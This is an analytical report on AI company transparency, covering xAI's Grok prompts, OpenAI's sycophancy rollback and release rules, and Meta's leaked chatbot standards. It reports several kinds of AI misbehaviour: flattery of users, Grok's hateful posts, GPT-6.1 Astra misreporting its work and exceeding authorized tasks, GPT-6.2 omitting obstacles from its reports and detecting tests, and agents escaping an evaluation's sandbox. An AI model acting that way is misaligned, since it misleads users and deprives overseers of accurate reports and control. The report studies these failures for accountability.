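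xAI's apology, dated 12 July, gave a different cause. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of "deprecated" instructions back into use. Developers call something deprecated when they have retired it but may not have removed it. The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account.

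xAI said it had identified three harmful lines through "ablations", which means removing parts and checking whether the behavior stops. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines could lead Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

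The computer scientist Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. That line, one of the three that xAI blamed, had influenced the chatbot for 16 hours without appearing on GitHub. The line that xAI deleted on 8 July also mentioned political correctness, but it was public and was not one of the three.

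Anyone who compared the public prompt with Grok's posts on 8 July had only some of the instructions Grok was following. Fortune reported on the new public instructions that morning, about nine hours after the code update. The article was right that xAI had changed them, but neither its reporter nor its readers could have known that Grok was by then also following others.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, because the public history begins in May 2025 and would not contain instructions that xAI had retired before then. Nothing suggests that the company deliberately hid the old lines. Willison criticized xAI for copying its prompts to GitHub by hand and argued that the repository (the public folder of files) should update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

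Automatic publication would help, because staff can manually publish only the changes they know they have made. But I would not expect it to be enough. If the retired lines came in from elsewhere in the code, an automatic copy of the main prompt file would have missed them too. To catch such lines, xAI would have to publish the fully assembled instructions that the model receives, with users' private material removed.

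The promises of review and monitoring did not prevent the July failure either. xAI attributed the failure to a code update, which a rule about reviewing prompts may not have covered, even though the update changed what the model read. The company said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. runs to about 3 p.m., so if "morning" meant morning in California, xAI took at least three more hours to disable the account.

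### A faulty prompt or a faulty model

xAI's explanation put the fault outside the model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, gives the same account. Musk had also blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

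On 12 July, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok from being either too left-wing or "mechahitler". He said that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). A foundation model is the large general model on which a company builds its products. Musk expected the next one, which he called V7, to be much better.

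If the prompt alone was at fault, removing the bad lines should have returned Grok to normal without retraining. If the foundation model was at fault, the tendency was still in the weights after xAI cleaned up the prompt, and only new training could remove it.

The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the company said the behavior followed a code update. xAI also said it could tie the behavior to particular lines. An ablation is the right kind of experiment for this, as long as the weights stay the same while the instructions vary. But xAI did not publish how many times it ran each version or how often the bad replies came back, so we have only its word for the result.

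Even a perfect ablation would not rule out the model as a contributing cause. It could show that this model wrote the antisemitic posts only when given the three lines, but not whether another model would have written them under the same instructions. The lines covered only style (bluntness, a matching tone and a human manner) and did not mention Jews or Hitler, so the content of the July posts had to come from somewhere else. In May, by contrast, the instruction itself supplied the offensive claim, if Grok's recitation was accurate.

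Some of it clearly came from users. xAI said the lines made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, and Musk complained that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The rest probably came from training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, since companies initially train such models on unfiltered online data.

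Post-training is supposed to keep that material in check, and it may have been inadequate. Futurism, citing The Information, reports that a person who had worked closely with Grok models said the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but the version released on X appeared to lack some basic controls that companies usually add after pre-training. This claim is anonymous and secondhand, so it should not carry much weight. If it is true, though, neither of the official explanations, Musk's "garbage" and the prompt, is enough to explain the posts.

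Musk's remark is also weaker evidence than it appears. He was talking about how hard it is to get Grok's politics right, which is a broader problem than the events of 8 July. The next day he complained about a "vast mountain" of left-wing material on the internet, so what he called "garbage" evidently included text he simply disagreed with. He also already wanted to retrain Grok on material he preferred, which gave him a reason to find fault with the existing training data.

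I think the prompt triggered the behaviour and the model's weights made it possible. Removing the three lines repaired Grok's deployed behaviour, because they had been pushing the chatbot toward hateful replies. But the removal gives no reason to think that the trained behaviour changed, and someone else could push the same model in the same direction with different words.

An outsider could at least partly test this by giving the three lines and the same hostile threads to several rival models and to Grok through its developer interface, repeating each request many times. If all the models gave antisemitic replies at similar rates, the instructions would be the main cause. If Grok did so far more often, the cause would be largely its weights or something else that xAI adds to requests.

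### The edits of 15 July

Soon after xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its log showed a search of Musk's posts for terms such as "Gaza" and "Hamas". The official prompt contained no instruction to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

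Willison's best guess was that the model "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that it should consult his views. When users asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. This fits Willison's guess, since only a question about Grok's own opinion gives it a reason to look for Musk's.

The published prompt contained no crude instruction to follow Musk, which made such an instruction a less likely explanation, though after the events of 8 July nobody could rule one out entirely. xAI suggested that the problem was in the model. In a comment added to the prompt by 13 July, the company wrote that relying on its developers' public remarks was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

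On 15 July xAI announced changes to the prompt instead. Willison (2025) found the most relevant one on GitHub, an instruction to base responses on "independent analysis" rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. This may well have stopped the searches. But if the comment of 13 July was right, the instruction was countering a tendency in the weights and would have to stay in the prompt until xAI trained that tendency out.

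Another edit dealt with the aftermath of the antisemitic posts. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked". After xAI took the old instructions out of the prompt, Grok could still find traces of the posts online.

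In its edited prompts, xAI brought back a qualified version of the line it had deleted on 8 July, so the most visible correction of the week lasted only briefly. The Decoder's report on the apology quotes the new version, under which Grok should still make "politically incorrect" claims if it can support them with empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims". This is consistent with xAI's view that other lines had caused the antisemitic posts.

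### What outsiders gained

Publishing the prompts still had benefits. In February 2025, users learned about a secret instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning, and in May they had to rely on what the chatbot recited. In July they could read the "politically incorrect" line in an official file, see xAI delete it, and track later edits as small as three added words. When OpenAI hurriedly edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, outsiders had no official text to compare.

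The AI Futures Project makes the strongest argument for publishing system prompts. Retraining a model takes weeks or months, so someone who wants to bias a chatbot on a whim will usually change its prompt, and a public prompt makes that easier to catch. The essay claims that nobody could then do this "without everyone knowing", but the events of July showed that this was too optimistic. The project did consider that a company might publish one prompt and run another, and it expected the ordinary penalties for corporate lying to discourage this. Those penalties help less when a company does not know which instructions its chatbot is following.

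A prompt history also lets people test older versions of a chatbot. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface. Reporters recreated older versions by applying the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

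By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If the reporters changed only the prompts, this is good evidence that xAI could alter Grok's politics without retraining it. It is also evidence that xAI could not control the changes precisely, since Musk presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left. But the test cannot fully recreate 8 July, because the published history lacks at least one of the lines that xAI blamed.

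The Future of Life Institute gave xAI credit for publishing its system prompts. In the institute's summer 2025 comparison, the only other company regularly disclosing its own chatbot's prompts was Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had done so since August 2024, and no scandal had forced it to. Its disclosures were incomplete too, because they did not cover the developer interface or, as Willison found, the descriptions of the model's tools.

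Prompts are only one part of what a company can disclose. A behavior specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec gives outsiders a standard for judging both prompts and answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found specifications from only two of the nine companies it graded. Combined with the institute's Winter 2025 comparison of system prompts, it gives this picture of the eight companies in both editions:

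| Company | System prompts, Winter 2025 | Detailed behavior specification, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for its website and mobile apps | Published |
| OpenAI | Not published | Published |
| xAI | Published on GitHub | None |
| Meta | Not published | None yet, but promised |
| Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not published | None |

xAI's openness about instructions did not extend to the model underneath. The Decoder noted in July 2025 that the company had released no system card, a document in which a developer typically describes a model's training and test results. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI no points at all for basic information about its model, though Google and OpenAI did no better. Without such information, an outsider who sees Grok's answers change under a constant prompt has very little to go on.

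### The repository in 2026

The Future of Life Institute overstated the repository's coverage in late 2025 when it described the repository as the full text of the prompts used "across its Grok product suite". The institute listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the "Grok Explain" feature and the Grok account on X, as well as text that xAI inserts before developers' requests. The list does not include Grok's personas, which are characters that users can choose to talk to.

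Outsiders learned about those instructions by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website had exposed the prompts for several personas, including a romantic anime character, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. xAI had instructed the conspiracy theorist persona to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. If the aim of publication is to let people object to bad instructions, xAI should have made this prompt one of the first it published.

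Outsiders could not tell whether the published prompt applied to Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its instructions. Willison later added that the apparent refusal might have been a display error, and that a prompt the chatbot did seem to reveal might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that there was no way to be sure.

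By 2026 the bigger problem was that the files were old. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page (now under the name SpaceXAI) listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several of its other projects there in August and September. The independent tracker SourcePulse had already rated the repository "Inactive" on its *grok-prompts* page in the spring, six months after the last change. Users had still opened three new issues in the previous 30 days.

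xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026* (2026), almost nine months after the last update. It is conceivable that xAI was still using the November prompts word for word, but that is hard to believe of a company that had edited them several times in one week of July 2025. More likely, it stopped keeping its promise to publish every change. The restrictions that xAI put on Grok's image generation in 2026 left no trace in the repository either.

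People who want to read newer instructions now have to look elsewhere. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, includes a text labeled as the Grok 4.2 prompt, alongside prompts from companies that never promised to publish theirs. Such copies can be useful, but as in May 2025, readers have a plausible text and no official version to check it against.

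## A company's own account and measurements: OpenAI's rollback and release rules

Most of what the public knows about why ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025, how the problem was fixed and what the results were comes from OpenAI itself. The company traced the problem to the model's training, which only it can inspect. When Grok misbehaved, by contrast, outsiders could read at least some of its instructions.

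OpenAI explained how its tests had failed, admitted a bad decision and later published figures for a retrained model. Those figures are the best evidence in the five cases that a company changed a model's trained behaviour to fit its stated principle. But OpenAI designed the test, chose the baseline and scored the answers itself.

### How users' approval outweighed the main signal

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but had focused too much on short-term feedback without allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

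In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI names the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes that weakened the primary reward signal. It adds that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that other changes in the update were meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If training takes a weighted average of the two scores, with user ratings counting for 20 percent, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If user ratings count for 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

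Suppose the 40 percent comes from two separate changes, each of which adds 20 percent and favors agreeable replies to the same degree. Engineers who test either change alone will find that candid replies still come out ahead, and only the combination fails. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model.

Real training is more complicated than an average of two scores, and OpenAI has not published its signals or their weights. It called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI could test the explanation directly by repeating the training without the ratings signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared, but it did not report such a test.

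It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Perhaps it had used them less directly before.

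ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, may have made the sycophancy worse for some people. OpenAI had seen cases of this but had no evidence of a broad effect. If memory does contribute, restoring an older model would not fix that part of the problem while the feature stayed on, because the older model would receive the same memories.

### Why good test results did not settle the matter

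OpenAI checks a new model in several ways before launch. It tests the model offline on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as math, coding and personality. Experts also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Its safety evaluations mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it.

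None of these deployment checks tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users, and a flattering chatbot can harm someone who has no bad intentions. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

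The A/B test was probably misleading, because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter should do well on such a test, so a good result could not show whether the model had become more helpful or just more flattering. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

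The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite a few testers' impressions, a decision it later described as the wrong call. Willison saw trusting the metrics over the testers as the biggest mistake of the episode.

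The decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. OpenAI does not say how many testers objected, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. A tester's unease is weak evidence of a problem if that tester finds every update slightly off. But these testers are there to catch what the metrics miss, so a company that overrules them whenever the metrics look good has little reason to consult them.

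### A prompt edit and a rollback

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gave no measurement of whether this worked. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of a later model, that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do.

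The rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

A rollback involves no new training, so the restored GPT-4o had not been trained on the complaints of that weekend. But OpenAI had already seen how it behaved with millions of people. The company called it "more balanced" but published no sycophancy score for it or for the version it replaced.

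Users may not have got back exactly the product they had before. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production", which suggests that the older weights ran under new instructions. If so, a comparison of ChatGPT on 26 April with ChatGPT in May would have shown the combined effects of the rollback and the prompt change.

Neither step removed the cause, which was how OpenAI trained its updates. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. A thumbs-up is weak evidence of long-term satisfaction, and OpenAI did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. It also did not say it would stop using the ratings signal, which it still called "often useful" in its second account.

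### The promises about future releases

The second account is mostly about release rules. Some of OpenAI's promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise of May 2025 | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch | A launch that OpenAI cancels or delays for such a reason, if it says so |
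| Block launches on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good | A cancelled launch where OpenAI explains that the evidence conflicted |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | Scores in system cards |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch | An invitation to take part |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test adherence to the Model Spec | New tests with published methods |
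| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes |

The promise to block launches is the most important, because it would have changed the decision in April. It is also the easiest to break without anyone noticing, because OpenAI did not specify how serious a behavior problem must be to stop a release.

Before the rollback, the company reviewed general behavior less formally than dangers such as bioweapons. The new rules put personality on the same list as deception, so a model could fail for being too flattering even if it never helped anyone commit a crime.

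### The GPT-5 scores

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores for a successor to GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, a little over three months after the rollback. This time it had changed the training to reduce sycophancy. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal. In April, a different reward signal had apparently pushed GPT-4o toward agreeable replies.

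GPT-5 was several models under one name. Its gpt-5-main model, the successor to GPT-4o, answered most questions quickly, while gpt-5-thinking reasoned longer before replying.

| Measurement | Most recent GPT-4o | GPT-5 model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 | gpt-5-main: 0.052 | 64% |
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 | gpt-5-thinking: 0.040 | 72% |
| Prevalence in live traffic, free users | Not published | gpt-5-main: not published | 69% |
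| Prevalence in live traffic, paid users | Not published | gpt-5-main: not published | 75% |

For gpt-5-main, the offline score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, a reduction of 64 percent. OpenAI describes the same result as "nearly 3x better".

The live figures come from early A/B tests, in which OpenAI examined a random sample of replies. They are useful because real users chose the questions. gpt-5-main improved slightly more in live use than in the offline test, which suggests that it had not merely learned to handle the kind of prompt in that test.

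This is much better evidence than Google offered when it reportedly moved Gemini to a new image model. OpenAI named the fault, described how it had trained against it, and measured the result in two ways. It seems reasonable to believe GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model it replaced.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o, which postdates the rollback. The company gave no score for the April update it had withdrawn or for the version it had restored, so the figures can't show how bad the update was or how much the rollback helped. They do show that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o still had plenty of room for improvement months after the rollback.

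The card also doesn't define the units. A score of 0.052 could be the share of replies that are sycophantic or an average of how sycophantic they are. The live figures are only relative, so a fall of 69 percent could take the rate from 10 percent of replies to 3.1 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 0.031 percent. In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them received one reply a week, a rate of 3.1 percent would mean 15.5 million sycophantic replies a week, and a rate of 0.031 percent would mean 155,000.

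### When the training target is also the test

OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5 and then reported sycophancy scores as the result. A model trained to lower a score will usually lower it, so the value of this result depends largely on whether the score measures what people mean by sycophancy.

If the grader reliably spots gushing praise but misses replies that leave out the main objection to a user's plan, training against it will remove the praise but may leave the omissions. The omissions are more harmful and harder for users to notice, but the scores would improve whether or not they remained. OpenAI does not say whether it used a separate grader or a separate definition of sycophancy for the final tests. Testing on live traffic does not solve this problem, since a person or a model still has to decide which of the sampled replies are sycophantic.

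An outsider can avoid this problem by writing a different test, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler did for ChatGPT after the rollback. If a model improves on several tests that its developer did not write, a narrow grader is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the new training signal, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways that may have contributed to the reduction. To isolate it, OpenAI would have needed to train a second GPT-5 identically except for the sycophancy signal. Training a second model of this size is expensive, but researchers who study how to reduce sycophancy can make such comparisons with smaller models.

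### Emotional reliance and the October update

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described emotional dependency as hard to measure and apparently rare. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. At the end of the month, it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with results from two new evaluations.

One of the two evaluations covers emotional reliance. The model responds in difficult conversations, and a second language model checks whether the response breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The score rose from 0.507 for the 15 August version to 0.976 for the October version, where 1 would mean no violations, so the rate of violations fell by 95 percent. On the other evaluation, which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the score rose from 0.273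 to 0.926.

These improvements are very large, but the choice of cases probably exaggerates them. OpenAI built the evaluations around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Those models were bound to score poorly, and a successor will probably do better on the same cases even if it has new failures elsewhere. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average use. Its broader estimate is a smaller improvement, with 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fall short of what it wants.

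Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but is a different fault. A chatbot can overpraise someone's spreadsheet without making that person dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's addendum gives no sycophancy score, so it doesn't show whether the October update increased or reduced sycophancy.

The update may also have made the model slightly less reliable on facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI does not say whether chance could explain the differences.

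OpenAI had already said in May that its release process did not cover emotional reliance. By the time it launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, in August, it had added an evaluation for sycophancy but not one for emotional reliance. It ran an emotional reliance evaluation on the model only after the launch.

### GPT-4o after the rollback

The rolled-back model stayed available longer than OpenAI seems to have planned. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many users complained, and within days it restored the older model for paying customers. OpenAI was then choosing to sell access to a model that had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the new default.

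One defense of this is that users were choosing the model deliberately, and OpenAI had promised after the rollback to give people more control over ChatGPT's personality. Its rule against sycophancy is also a default that users may override. But someone who prefers GPT-4o has not necessarily asked for flattery and may not recognize it. The same problem made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a poor guide in April.

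OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model. The Journal also linked several deaths to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though some of the cases involved other models, and these links do not establish that a chatbot caused the deaths. The flattering update was live for less than a week, so if the allegations against GPT-4o have merit, the problem was probably not limited to the version OpenAI withdrew.

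### Sycophancy in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI's later system cards make it hard to track sycophancy. The safety chapters of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover disallowed content in detail but give no sycophancy score. The much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model of September 2026. Its table of contents lists chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy.

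This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process but never said it would publish the results each time. OpenAI may still run the tests privately or under another name. The tests may also have become too easy to be informative, as some of its older safety tests did. But when the company defended its progress in October 2026, according to Digital Trends, it cited a reduction of more than two-thirds with GPT-5, which appears to be the figure from August 2025.

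By contrast, OpenAI now regularly tests for emotional reliance, using long simulated conversations in which another model plays the user and reacts to what the chatbot writes. This is an improvement on fixed prompts because dependence develops over many exchanges. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower on this test, but OpenAI found that the decline was not statistically significant and saw no increase in undesirable responses among live users.

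For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used a more realistic form of offline evaluation. It took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new version of the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. To check the method, OpenAI had the previous model redo its own replies. The rates should have matched those in the original conversations, but they differed. OpenAI acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. Few outsiders could have found this error, because they don't have the conversations.

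Comparisons over time are even harder. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from other cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Nearly three weeks after launch, it also corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test wrongly. To its credit, OpenAI logged the correction, but to outsiders the original scores had looked as reliable as the corrected ones.

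### When a bad result blocks a launch

The promise to block launches leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. In 2026 it launched GPT-5.5 Instant even though the model did significantly worse than its predecessor on two tests run without outside safeguards. The score for avoiding disallowed gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and the score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806.

OpenAI released the model anyway. To compensate for the decline in the model's trained behavior in these areas, it added a safeguard outside the model against graphic erotic content, along with further restrictions for users it believes are under 18. The release did not break the company's promise, because these categories were not among the behavior problems it had listed in May 2025, but it shows that a measured decline need not stop a launch.

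Deception was among the behaviors OpenAI tested for before releasing GPT-5.5. Compared with the previous model, rates were higher in some categories of deception and lower in others. Fabricated facts appeared to have increased, though the company suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had created false alarms. It may well have been right, but the company that decided whether to believe this unfavorable result had also run the test and wanted to launch the model.

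The best evidence that OpenAI takes the promise seriously is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

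OpenAI held back a more capable product because of how it behaved, much as it had promised to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain said it is hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

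Other pressures may explain the decision equally well. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another agent had got past its network restrictions. After that, OpenAI would have had difficulty releasing a model that exceeded its authority under any rules. It had already introduced alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of Astra models, citing the incident and Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

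The GPT-6.1 Astra case also did not test the hardest part of OpenAI's promise. In April 2025, the formal results were good and only the testers' impressions were bad, and OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight next time. With Astra, the problem showed up in the formal tests. There is still no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because its experts disliked a model that scored well.

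Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) evidently covers this fault.

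That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, which was how the model "communicates back to the user" about what it has done. OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be far better than GPT-6.1 at this.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes when it is being tested. thezvi argues that this makes similar scores more worrying than they look, because they are a less reliable guide to how the model behaves with real users.

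## Leaked documents and court testimony: Meta's deleted passages

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the flattering update and its test scores. Much of what the public knows about Meta's chatbots and children came out against the company's wishes, first through a leak to Reuters and then through a lawsuit in New Mexico. Nobody at Meta wrote this material for the public, which makes it more candid than a press statement. It is also incomplete, because Reuters saw the rulebook from before the deletion but not the revised text, and the test results that came up in court predate the deletion by two months.

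### What the standards allowed

The "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's chief ethicist and several departments had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One sample of an acceptable reply complimented an eight-year-old's looks. According to Global News, the rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone at Meta had evidently considered where to set the limit, so the passages are unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

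In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the standards repeatedly used children in examples, even though the company says it bars them from its platforms. Meta's minimum age is 13. If the people who wrote the rules included these examples because they knew younger children lie about their age, which is the charitable explanation, they should have made the rules stricter.

Other sections covered race, false information and violence. The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. They also let Meta AI write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. For many requests, they gave both an acceptable and an unacceptable response. For example, a chatbot could deflect a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by drawing her with an enormous fish.

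Willison (2025) called the contents "grim" but was frustrated that such documents are confidential, because they are among the best descriptions of how a company expects its chatbot to behave. A contractor judging a borderline reply gets far more help from a page of worked examples than from a principle such as "reliability and safety".

### What Meta removed and what it kept

Meta removed the passages in early August 2025, after Reuters had sent it questions and before the article appeared on 14 August. The letter from Markey's office dates the revision to after the article made the guidelines public. The actual order of events is only slightly more favorable to Meta, which did not act until a journalist asked.

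Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". If they were, a contractor who followed the rulebook would have broken those policies, which would help explain the uneven enforcement Stone admitted.

Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised other passages the news agency had flagged. He did not identify them, but the company had no comment on an example that allowed Meta AI to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and a company's own product producing it.

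Because Meta kept the revised document private, outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, replaced the deleted passages. Deleting a sentence that permits something does not forbid it. Unless the new text explicitly bans chatbots from flirting with children and gives examples, graders who see it happen have to rely on their own judgment or on the general policies that Meta had already failed to enforce consistently.

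### From a rulebook to a model's weights

A company's rulebook is available to its chatbot as text only if someone puts it in the prompt. The standards could affect the weights of Meta's models only through people, or automated graders, that applied them. Meta does not appear to have described how it used the standards in training, but companies usually use a rulebook at two points in post-training. Staff or contractors consult it when they write example answers, and graders consult it when they mark the model's replies as acceptable or unacceptable, or pick the better of two. Because people cannot grade replies as fast as training produces them, engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the graders' choices and supply the scores.

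After training, the rule remains in the two models only as tendencies in their weights, so deleting the page it was written on changes neither model.

The standards listed what chatbots may do, and by their own terms did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. Such a permission removes the penalty for flirting with children, though it does not directly teach a model to do it. Which reply scores highest then depends on the other aims of training. If graders like lively replies that stay in character, a chatbot that plays along with a teenager's romantic story may score higher than one that changes the subject. The model may also have learned to write romance from the novels and websites in its pre-training, in which case it needed a penalty to stop it from doing so with a child.

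Adding a few new grades may not be enough to correct this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under the old rules graders made 10,000 comparisons between a reply that plays along with a teenager's romantic story and one that declines. The rules allowed both, and graders preferred playing along 70 percent of the time. Meta then bans playing along and collects 1,000 new comparisons, in which graders prefer it 2 percent of the time. If engineers pool the old and new data, graders will still have preferred the banned reply in 7,020 of 11,000 comparisons, or 64 percent. A reward model trained on the pooled data would learn to give playing along the higher score in most cases.

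To avoid this, Meta would have to regrade or discard the old comparisons, check the example answers, retrain the reward model and then the chatbot, and release the new version. These steps are routine, and a company that updates its models regularly could do much of the work as part of its next update. But they take far longer than deleting a paragraph, and someone has to decide to do them.

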